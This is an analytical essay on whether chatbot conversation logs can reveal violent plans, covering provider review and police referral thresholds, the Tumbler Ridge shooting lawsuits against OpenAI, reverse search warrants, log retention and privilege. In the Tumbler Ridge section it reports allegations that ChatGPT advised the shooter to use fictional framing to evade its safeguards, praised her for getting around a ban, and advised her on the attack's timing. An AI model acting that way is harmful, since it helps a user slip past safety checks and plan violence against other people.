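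Providers don't send every automated flag to the police, so a fairer calculation includes human review. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the million flagged accounts, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours a year. That is the work of about 93 full-time employees, which a large company can afford.

Suppose the reviewers pass on 80% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones. The police then receive referrals for about 720 dangerous people and 10,000 harmless ones, so about one referral in 15 is correct, up from one in 1,100. The improvement comes entirely from reviewers rejecting false alarms.

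The 1% figure may be too low, because the detector has already screened out everyone who writes only about recipes and spreadsheets. The harmless people who remain, such as the nurse with the hospital thriller, are the ones who write most like attackers. If reviewers passed on 10% of this group, they would refer 100,000 harmless people, and one referral in 140 would be right.

### What the companies do

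According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems first look for warning signs in what users write and do, using tools such as classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash matching, which checks files against the digital fingerprints of known files. A trained employee then reviews the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. OpenAI says automated systems may find a signal without fully capturing intent.

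The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a rule violation or send the case for more detailed review. OpenAI bans users for serious violations, tries to close their other accounts and lets them appeal. A few cases go to a deeper investigation that assesses risk with structured criteria. If the conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies police.

The company's policy on suicide is different. It points suicidal users toward helplines but, out of respect for their privacy, does not automatically refer them to the police, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert when reviewers see possible signs of acute distress.

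According to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, Anthropic's standard for disclosing limited information is a "good-faith belief" that doing so is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. That wording doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The newspaper found only a handful of cases where AI companies had reported disturbing content to police, though such reports may never appear in public records.

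OpenAI doesn't publish how many users it flags, reviews or refers for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* does list 126,597 child safety reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children between January and June 2026. Such reports can depend much less on inferring intent, because possessing an abuse image is itself a crime and software can often recognize a known image. Software has no comparable way to identify violent intent.

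Police can also approach OpenAI first. They made 28 emergency requests for user data in those six months. In the previous six, OpenAI received 10 and disclosed data in response to one. These requests concern people the authorities already had some reason to worry about, so they don't show how well the company's own detectors work. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many people it referred to police and how many of them turned out to be dangerous.

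Search companies do not appear to publish any comparable procedure for reading a person's queries, judging whether they are planning violence and alerting the police. Google shows a crisis line above the results when someone searches for suicide methods, but it doesn't have to judge the individual to do so, and a harmless person loses nothing by seeing it. The detectives who visited the Catalano family about their searches were acting on a tip from an employer.

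The difference may arise because a search engine mostly points to other people's pages, whereas a chatbot's provider can expect blame for what its own product tells an attacker. Someone who moves from searching to chatting may leave a shorter record, but at least one large chatbot company employs people to read the suspicious parts of it. This gives chat logs a practical advantage that doesn't depend on how candid users are.

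### Tumbler Ridge: the first account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. More than two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

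*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged her conversations several times that month and that employees debated whether to contact Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold.

Court documents describe the flag as one for "gun violence activity and planning", according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). That label covers everything the detector is meant to catch, so it does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's conclusion that it saw no credible and imminent planning. The reviewers had to decide whether this particular user had a real plan that she would soon carry out.

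The Wall Street Journal reported that she had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). It is unclear which messages the reviewers read, and much of the most alarming material in the lawsuits may date from after the ban. But Johnson (2026), reporting for CTV News, describes a conversation from spring 2025 in which she revealed violent thoughts, so at least some of the material is older.

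Reviewers checked whether an attack was imminent, and it was eight months away. They may have been right that she had no imminent plan in June. The test suits a message that says "Friday, at closing time", but people often decide on a goal long before they choose the date and the means, as Bratman's account of partial plans would predict. By the time a plan passes the test, there may be very little time left to prevent it.

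### Stories about a shooting

Much of what the public knows about the chats comes from an amended complaint against OpenAI by Mark Stacey, whose wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant who died. It alleges that Van Rootselaar repeatedly had ChatGPT write stories in which she committed gun violence, including a mass shooting in a mall, according to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026). CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that, according to the filings, she played out a scenario like the eventual attack dozens of times.

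Anyone reading one of these stories in 2025 would have had to judge whether it expressed fantasy or real intent, the question that divided the judges in Valle's case. Violent fiction is common in chat logs, and OpenAI's policy lists fiction among the reasons people discuss violence. Presumably fewer people write themselves into the story as the killer, but nobody has published how many do, so the likelihood ratio for that kind of story is unknown.

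The fictional framing may also have been partly a disguise. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on using fictional or hypothetical framing to get around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If that is accurate, that exchange reveals more than the stories that followed it. It still wouldn't prove a plan, because a frustrated horror writer might want the same advice.

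According to NPR, the complaint also alleges that she sent ChatGPT over a hundred questions about real weapons from June 2025 to February 2026, covering explosives and how to alter her firearms and magazines, and that the chatbot handled them like any other request. Writing a story doesn't require a working magazine, so these questions are evidence of something outside the fiction. But taken alone, many could have come from a hobbyist.

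Two warning signs together could be far stronger evidence than either alone. Suppose that one harmless user in 10,000 writes stories in which they are the shooter, and one in 1,000 asks about modifying guns. If the two habits are unrelated, only one harmless user in 10 million does both, or 100 people in a billion. If there are also 1,000 users plotting attacks and 100 of them do both, half of the users who do both are dangerous.

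But writing about guns and asking how to modify them are probably related habits, because people who write about guns want to know how they work. If one in ten of the harmless writers also asks about modifying guns, 10,000 harmless people have both habits, and only about one in 100 people with both is dangerous. So the best case for finding attackers in chat logs relies on combinations of details, and a combination is less useful the more often harmless people share it. Providers could measure how often they do from their own logs.

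### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account on the same device. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT congratulated her on getting around the ban and told her that, since nobody had contacted her, OpenAI was almost certainly just enforcing its terms of service.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who come back, but that it found this account only after her name became public. The company then gave the account to the police. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had not referred any of the later conversations to law enforcement.

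This was a failure to connect two records, and a more sensitive detector for violent text might not have fixed it. A reviewer who knew about the ban would have assumed, before reading the second account, that its user was much more likely to be dangerous than other users. Another drawback of the ban was that it ended the only log that OpenAI's reviewers knew to be worrying.

Police had also visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it. If one in 5,000 people with that history were planning serious violence, a flag with a ratio of 900 would raise the probability for such a person to about 15%, compared with less than 0.1% for an ordinary user. The true ratio would probably be lower in this group, since people in crisis write more dark material. Neither the police, who had the history, nor OpenAI, which had the conversations,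 could do this calculation alone.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Canadian ministers then summoned the company to a meeting. Evan Solomon, the minister O'Leary wrote to, said afterward that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

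In the February 26 letter, O'Leary described changes that loosened the referral threshold, some of which OpenAI had introduced several months earlier. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting police.

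O'Leary also wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. The same text would have led to a different result, which suggests that the threshold for referral mattered at least as much as what the log did or didn't show.

Anyone can write a rule that catches an already known case, so judging the new rule requires knowing how many other accounts looked similar in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were five, few people would object to referring all six to police. If there were 50,000, OpenAI would send police a huge number of harmless people under the new rule. OpenAI hasn't published that number, so outsiders can't tell whether the change was an overdue correction or an overreaction to one terrible case.

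### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defense

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. More than 30 complaints have come before one federal judge in San Francisco, Jacqueline Corley. Many followed in early September, after what British Columbia's premier, David Eby, described as OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued too, over the company's failure to notify authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

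OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing in part that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The company also cites users' First Amendment right to receive information.

OpenAI says it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI moves to dismiss Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

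The comparison with a therapist favors OpenAI in one way, because a therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, knows their histories and can ask them what they mean, while a provider has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through text. A duty to warn about every threatening message would produce the million false alarms in the example. But the plaintiffs' case concerns an account that OpenAI's systems had already flagged, its staff had read and its leaders had discussed. The user was no longer a random one by then, so the base rate for all users is a much weaker excuse.

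Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned. OpenAI would find it harder to say that it had no warning about Van Rootselaar, though a warning is different from knowing her plan.

OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers give some support to OpenAI's defense of the chatbot's behavior, although they don't show what it wrote when it didn't refuse. They are much less helpful to OpenAI on whether it could have noticed her, because 1,800 refusals to one user are an unusually clear signal, and OpenAI's own software generated them.

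The number of refusals is hard to interpret without a comparison. Someone who wrote explicit stories as prolifically as the WildChat fan-fiction writer could get many refusals without planning any harm.

The plaintiffs say that changes to ChatGPT in fall 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI disputes this. It says that after a series of safety responses, she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the company. If so, the stricter answers limited what she could get from ChatGPT, but they also left OpenAI able to see less of her activity. She did not stop using it entirely, and according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT advised her on the timing of the attack less than three hours before it began.

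On December 3 Corley ordered the release of the chat logs quoted in the filings, effective December 8, except for conversations that could help someone make explosives or other weapons. The released passages are evidence of what the chats contained, but plaintiffs' lawyers chose them to support a claim, much as prosecutors chose Rinderknecht's prompts.

### The price of a lower threshold

Referrals can be justified even when they produce many false alarms. In the earlier example, reviewers sent police 720 dangerous people and 10,000 harmless ones, or about 14 harmless people for each dangerous one. Suppose only one in ten planned attacks would go ahead without a visit, and a visit prevents one in five of those. Police would then make about 700 needless visits for each attack they prevented. Many people would accept 700 awkward visits to stop a school shooting.

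They might feel differently about lowering the threshold further. Suppose the reviewers now pass on 90% of the dangerous users and 5% of the harmless ones. Police receive 90 more dangerous people, but also 40,000 more harmless ones. Each additional dangerous person comes with about 444 wrongful referrals, compared with 14 before. On the same assumptions about prevention, that is more than 22,000 needless visits for each additional attack prevented. Lowering a worthwhile threshold slightly can therefore not be worthwhile, even if the average across all referrals still looks tolerable.

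A wrongful visit can do harm, because police who expect a killer may arrive armed at the home of someone who is frightened or mentally ill. Storyboard18 reports that critics of OpenAI's policy have compared the danger to "swatting", in which a false report sends armed officers to an innocent person's home. Nobody seems to have published a count of wrongful visits that began with a chatbot company's report. Tens of thousands of weak leads could also delay officers' response to a strong one.

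Police visits don't guarantee prevention either. Officers had already been to Van Rootselaar's home and taken guns away before the attack. According to the lawsuit, a report from OpenAI might have led them to intervene more firmly. That is plausible, because they would have learned something from the chats that they apparently hadn't learned from the earlier visits, but it can only be a guess.

The other harm is to people who never meet a police officer. Someone who types "I want to hurt everyone who did this to me" may be in despair and have no plan. If they expect the message to bring the police, they may stop writing and never see a suggestion to call a helpline or a friend. OpenAI handles suicide separately to avoid this. But messages about suicide and messages about hurting others overlap, as they did for a shooter who killed herself, and a distressed user can't know which kind a reviewer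 will think they have sent.

The detector would also get worse if users fell silent. Suppose news of police referrals led a third of the 900 plotters it would have caught to stop writing about their plans. The detector would then catch only 600. If harmless users carried on as before, there would still be a million false alarms, and only about one in 1,700 flagged users would be dangerous. If distressed but harmless people fell silent first, there would be fewer false alarms and the flags would be more accurate, but only because the people who most needed help had stopped asking for it.

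The threshold can be lower when the response is less drastic. A chatbot can suggest a helpline on very weak evidence, and OpenAI has announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify. A reviewer could also ask police to compare a name with their own records before anyone visits. In Van Rootselaar's case, that check might have linked the violent chats to the record of the removed guns. But such checks would also give police the names of thousands of people who had done nothing except write something alarming.

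## Who holds the logs and who can obtain them

A chat log can make up for lost searches only if it still exists and someone with a reason to read it can get it. A chatbot company's reviewers can open a conversation soon after a detector flags it. Police generally need a warrant to get it, and a threatened neighbor has no way to see it.

### One company or several

Search was highly concentrated long before people started using chatbots. Google had 92% of the market worldwide and 89% in the United States, according to prosecutors' groups in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a case about search records that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court heard in 2024. Chief Justice Todd (2025) cites their figures in a separate opinion. Shares are harder to state for chatbots because people also reach the same models through office software and other companies' products, but ChatGPT is clearly the leader. Pfefferkorn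 puts its weekly users at more than a tenth of the world's population, and Pew's 2026 survey found that Americans used it more than any other chatbot.

Someone who switches from Google to ChatGPT moves from one dominant company to another. The bigger change is in how many other companies have a record. Suppose a man wants to hide a tracking device in his wife's car. If he searches on Google and visits a car forum and a shop's website, those sites may also have records. His network operator can usually tell which sites he visited, although encryption hides what he typed. If he asks a chatbot instead, the operator can tell only that he connected to a chatbot.

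Someone whose plan requires a tracker still has to buy it, so the shop will have the order whether he used a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbots mostly remove the records of reading about a plan, and have much less effect on the records of buying, traveling or phoning. The loss of records is greatest for plans that need knowledge but little equipment.

Several partial records can be more dependable than one good one. Suppose Google, the forum, the shop and the network operator each have a 50% chance of still holding a useful record when police ask. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

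1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.94

A chatbot provider would have to keep 94% of its logs to be as dependable. But the surviving record might show only a visit to a forum, while the chat might include the man's reason for wanting to track his wife. The chances also aren't really independent, because someone who disguises his connection may hide from several of these companies at once.

A chatbot company holds the questions, the answers and the dates together, so police who already have a suspect can get them all with one warrant. When police don't have a suspect, they depend on that one company's judgment about what to report. An employer noticed the searches that sent detectives to the Catalano home, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats and overruled its decision not to report them.

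A single store of conversations is also an attractive target for thieves, and for officials who want to know more than the law allows. AOL's release of search data showed how much one company's mistake can expose. A similar release of chats would also expose many of the explanations that people leave out of search queries.

A chat may reach more people than the user expects. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. If the allegation is true, more people could notice a dangerous plan or leak a harmless secret. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in a different privacy suit, OpenAI argued that its terms expressly tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

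### Chats that leave no lasting log

When someone runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own computer, no company receives the prompts. The site that supplied the model may have a record of the download, and police who seize the computer may find saved conversations on it. Those conversations can help police after a crime, when they know whose computer to seize, but they give nobody a chance to notice the plan beforehand.

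Using an open-weight model doesn't guarantee this privacy, because many people run one through a hosting company, which may keep its own logs. The role-players on OpenRouter do this, and their example also shows that using an open-weight model is poor evidence of a harmful plan.

Local models could still weaken detection. If some people planning violence switched to them, their plans would no longer appear in a provider's logs for its detector to flag, and the provider could not tell from those logs that anyone was missing.

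Some business customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't store prompts after answering them. The customer may still keep its own copy. If a hospital keeps a copy of what its employees type, for example, its managers can read the conversations even though the chatbot company can't.

How long an ordinary user's logs are kept depends on the user's settings and on the company. The periods below were the usual ones under the policies the main providers had published by late 2025. Companies often revise these policies.

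| Provider | Ordinary chats | Deleted or temporary chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, with back-end copies for up to five years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default | Up to 72 hours for chats with activity saving turned off |

Each company made exceptions, such as for legal demands or for chats it had flagged or selected for human review. The provider's detectors can therefore examine a temporary chat while it lasts, but an investigator who asks for it two months later will probably find nothing. Jurors at the Palisades trials saw prompts that Rinderknecht wrote about six months before the fire and could have erased by deleting the conversations in time.

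A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025 the judge handling evidence in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered most consumer accounts and stayed in force until that September. OpenAI therefore kept conversations beyond the 30 days it had promised, even though the users had no part in the lawsuit.

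In the same case, OpenAI told the court that searching its stored conversations would mean unpacking billions of them. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organizations have since asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If they are right, OpenAI could more easily tell police who had typed a particular thing than its statement to the court suggested.

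### Who searched for this address?

Police have for years asked Google to identify people who searched for particular terms. In July 2016, a man abducted a woman from her home near Milton, Pennsylvania, and raped her. State police had no suspect, so they obtained a reverse warrant ordering Google to identify anyone who had searched for her name or address in the week before the attack.

More than a year later, Google reported that someone using a particular IP address had searched for the address twice a few hours before the assault. *Your Google search history can be used against you in court* (Scolforo, 2026) reports that this led police to the home of John Edward Kurtz, a state prison guard. They followed him, collected a cigarette butt he had thrown away and matched its DNA to the attacker's. He then confessed to this rape and to attacks involving four other women.

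Google had returned records of 57 searches, and a prosecutor said that many came from first responders trying to find the house after the crime. If Kurtz made two of them, his share was about 3.5%. The first responders and the rapist may have typed the same words, in which case the wording did little to distinguish them (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Kurtz's searches stood out because of when they were made. A chatbot would probably have recorded little more, since someone who only wants to find a house has no reason to explain why.

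Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld Kurtz's conviction in December 2025, but the justices disagreed about why. Three said he couldn't expect his Google searches to be private. Justice David Wecht reasoned that anyone who wants to keep such material private "does not have to click on Google". Three others said police had probable cause, the degree of suspicion a warrant requires. The seventh justice dissented, saying probable cause takes more than a "bald hunch" that the rapist had used Google.

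Todd was one of the three who relied on probable cause. The house was remote and the husband was away, which suggested that the attacker had planned the crime. Because almost everyone uses Google, Todd found a "fair probability" that the attacker had used it to research the victim. EFF and two associations of defense lawyers replied that an attacker who already knew her wouldn't have needed to look up her address. They also argued that a warrant should require probable cause for every user whose searches it covers.

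The two sides were estimating different probabilities. If there was a 60% chance that the rapist had searched for the address, police had good reason to think that Google held evidence of the crime. But if only one or two of the dozens of people who had searched for it could be the rapist, the chance that any particular searcher was guilty was a few percent at most. Both figures can be correct, so the two sides disagree about which one the law should use.

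Police investigating a fatal arson in Colorado used a warrant to ask Google who had searched for the address of the house during a 15-day period. Google gave them the IP addresses for 61 searches by eight accounts, which helped them identify three teenage suspects. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court found the warrant defective because it lacked "individualized probable cause", but it let prosecutors use the evidence because police had acted in good faith.

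An address on a quiet street is close to the best case for a reverse warrant, because few people have a reason to search for it. Police investigating bombings in Austin, Texas, asked for everyone who had searched for terms such as "pipe bomb", which students, worried residents and people following the news might also type. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a similar problem in Washington, where someone planted pipe bombs near the headquarters of both main political parties on the eve of the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Google complied with earlier warrants in the investigation, but secretly fought a 2023 demand for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two headquarters. It called the demand "grossly overbroad".

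Google is still contesting such warrants. *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"* (Aldrete, 2026) describes the company's challenge to a demand for data on people who searched for certain keywords, which Las Vegas police hoped would give them a lead in a homicide. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits general warrants, which let officers search widely without saying whom or what they are looking for.

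Users can seldom mount such a challenge themselves. Abdalla and Ross (2026), in *Exploring the Human Rights Implications of "Reverse Searches" Across Jurisdictions*, cite law professor Vivek Krishnamurthy's point that existing protections mostly suit people whom police have already identified as targets. Someone whose innocent search is among 57 results has little opportunity to object, so in practice their privacy depends on how far the provider is willing to contest the request.

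### The Supreme Court's location ruling

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned another kind of reverse warrant. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Midlothian, Virginia, had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify devices that were near a place at a certain time. The Court ruled that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtain a phone's location history from a company. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

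The reasoning conflicts with part of the Pennsylvania decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the 6–3 majority that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Using a search engine is about as ordinary as carrying a phone, so Wecht's point that nobody has to click on Google now looks weaker. Owens's law review note, *When Queries Become Clues*, argues that obtaining search queries is a Fourth Amendment search even when the company has partly removed the users' identities.

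*Chatrie* might still have made no difference to Kurtz. If obtaining his queries was a search, police ordinarily needed a warrant, and they had one. A court would then have to decide whether the warrant was valid, a question the Supreme Court did not finally settle even for location data. Courts will also have to decide whether the reasoning in *Chatrie* covers what people type as well as where they go.

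A provider's own decisions can affect access to logs as much as a court's. After an earlier ruling in the *Chatrie* case, Google challenged more than 3,000 geofence warrants, and police withdrew about half of them, according to Abdalla and Ross. Pfefferkorn reports that such warrants had grown to over a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States before it changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. A chatbot company could likewise store conversations in a form it can't search, but that would make it harder for the company itself to look for dangerous users.

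### Finding one user from known prompts

The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data worked quite differently from the one in Kurtz's case. Pfefferkorn explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that US Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several hidden websites for child abuse images. The administrator told an undercover agent in a chat about using ChatGPT, and shared some prompts and parts of the replies. In 2025 investigators included this text in a warrant to OpenAI and asked whose account it came from. OpenAI apparently answered with a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect.

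The number of harmless people a warrant can be expected to catch is:

expected false matches = number of harmless users × probability that each typed the words

Suppose a service has a billion users and one in 100,000 has typed "pipe bomb" for a harmless reason. A warrant for everyone who typed the phrase would include those 10,000 people. If a long and peculiar prompt had a one in 100 billion chance of coming from any given harmless user, the expected number of false matches would be 0.01. Including ChatGPT's reply in the search narrows it further, because the model usually words its answer differently each time, even to the same prompt.

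The number of other people who have used the same words matters more than a prompt's length. Thousands of students may paste the same homework question, and a long prompt can become common by spreading on social media. OpenAI can count these users more easily than police can estimate their number.

A distinctive prompt can also identify someone without revealing any intent. Even a request for a poem on an unusual subject could do this. In the Homeland Security case, investigators already had evidence of the crime and needed the chat only to identify the administrator, so the warrant gives little support to the claim that conversations expose harmful plans.

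The four demands in the table show how much depends on the wording police start with.

| Investigation | What police asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania rape | Searches for the victim's name or address | 57 searches, many by first responders |
| Colorado arson | Searches for the address of the house | 61 searches by eight accounts |
| Washington pipe bombs | Searches for two party headquarters | Google fought a demand covering hundreds of users |
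| Hidden websites | The account behind known ChatGPT prompts and replies | Apparently a spreadsheet of account data |

Police might next ask a chatbot company to identify every user who discussed a subject, such as how to poison someone. According to Best Lawyers, the chatbot demands seen so far have targeted particular suspects, and a demand for everyone who asked about a topic would run into the ban on general warrants. It also says the free-speech objection under the First Amendment is stronger for prompts than for search keywords.

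Such a request would also be harder to carry out on chats than on searches. People who want the same fact tend to type similar keywords into a search engine, but they describe it to a chatbot in many different ways, so looking for an exact phrase would miss most of them. Asking a model to find every conversation with the same meaning would catch more of them, but it would also catch innocent users, such as a nurse writing a thriller. A longer prompt can therefore make it harder to search fairly for a topic, even though it can make a known conversation easier to find.

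OpenAI's policy requires police to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn notes that handing over a list of everyone who typed a certain prompt would violate that policy. But the policy is OpenAI's own rule, and a judge could still order the company to hand over such a list.

### Whether the Stored Communications Act applies

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, limits when companies may disclose the messages they store for users and sets out what police need to obtain them. Congress wrote it with services like email in mind. Lawyers disagree about whether a conversation with a machine counts as a communication.

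Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, argues that it does and that police therefore need a warrant. When someone visits a website, their browser exchanges information with another computer. Courts have treated such exchanges as electronic communications for over 20 years, although no second person is involved. They have also treated search queries and the text people enter in online forms as the contents of communications, and a prompt is hard to distinguish from these. Pfefferkorn argues that the chatbot's reply is covered too, because it also conveys information.

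Two specialists in surveillance law, Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, reach a similar conclusion from the history of the legislation. The government has also acted as though the Act applies. The agent who sought the Homeland Security warrant cited it, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied a standard form for email. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. That warrant is sealed, so it isn't known which law the FBI relied on.

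On December 3, 2026, the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits ruled that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reported. OpenAI had cited the Act, along with a Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation, as a reason to keep the shooter's chats sealed. The ruling is narrow. The judge was deciding whether the public could see court records in a civil case, and OpenAI had the burden of giving specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. Its failure to meet that burden doesn't establish that the Act excludes ChatGPT, but other litigants will probably cite the decision when they seek chat logs.

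Whether the Act applies to chatbots affects how freely a provider can report conversations voluntarily. Where it applies, the Act generally prohibits a company that serves the public from giving the contents of messages to the government without legal process. One exception covers emergencies in which the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. That exception fits a conversation about an attack on Friday much better than a series of disturbing stories with no date. If the Act doesn't apply to chatbots, a provider can report vague fears more freely, which leaves users less protected when those fears are wrong.

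Even without the Act, the Constitution may require police to get a warrant. EFF argues that the Fourth Amendment protects prompts just as it protects letters and emails. Lawyers on a panel summarized by the law firm Perkins Coie were more cautious, saying that this protection could depend on how a chatbot service collects, stores and shares conversations. OpenAI's argument that users agreed to disclosure could therefore hurt those users, because prosecutors might quote the same terms to argue that they had no right to expect privacy.

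The companies' stated policies also differ, so a user's protection may depend on which chatbot they use. OpenAI says it gives police the content of conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Pfefferkorn found xAI's policy more ambiguous because it mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants. Prosecutors can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval.

### How often governments ask

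Governments have made few requests to OpenAI for user data, given the number of people who use ChatGPT. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Emergency requests have also risen more recently. Pfefferkorn expects the total to keep growing, because once one agency has obtained data from a company, others learn what the company can provide.

We can tell little from these counts about how many people's conversations police have read, because one request may concern a single account or everyone who typed a phrase. Google doesn't publish how many keyword warrants it receives, so nobody outside the company can say how common they are. EFF wants chatbot companies to count bulk orders separately, warn users before complying so that users can object, and promise to fight bulk orders in court.

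Government figures also leave out private lawsuits. In the copyright case, a single court order gave news publishers access to 20 million conversations, with steps to remove users' identities. That is far more than police could obtain from 71 ordinary requests about individual suspects, and the publishers had no interest in what users intended.

### Privilege

The law keeps some conversations out of court even when they would be excellent evidence of intent. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice. Other rules protect what people tell a doctor or therapist.

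In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of fraud, had used the chatbot to work on his possible defense and later shared the resulting documents with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, including to the government. He also held that the documents didn't become privileged when Heppner sent them to his lawyers.

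Heppner also invoked the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this argument because Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, though the result might have been different if they had. A provider that deletes its logs promptly can't protect a user who saves the conversation. Investigators found the documents on devices they seized from Heppner, so they didn't need Anthropic's copy.

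That same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case. The judge refused to make the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, hand over material from using ChatGPT to prepare the case. Work product usually loses its protection only if it is disclosed to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. The judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so typing into it did not count as disclosure to an opponent.

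Differences in the facts help reconcile the two rulings. The Michigan plaintiff was doing work a lawyer would otherwise have done, while Heppner had lawyers but acted on his own. But the judges also thought about chatbots differently. Rakoff treated the provider as an outsider who had received the information, while the Michigan judge focused on the software. Neither ruling creates a general right to keep chats secret.

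OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for such a right, saying that conversations with an AI should be protected like those with a lawyer or doctor. The best argument for it, which also underlies the existing privileges, is that people get better help when they can speak openly. Someone who asks a chatbot about abuse or addiction may need that help as much as a therapist's patient does. OpenAI would benefit too, because a privilege could spare it from demands like the one in the copyright case.

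It would be hard to justify giving OpenAI a therapist's confidentiality without also imposing some version of a therapist's duty to warn, which OpenAI says it doesn't have. Therapists can also lose their licenses for breaking a confidence, a penalty that doesn't apply to a chatbot.

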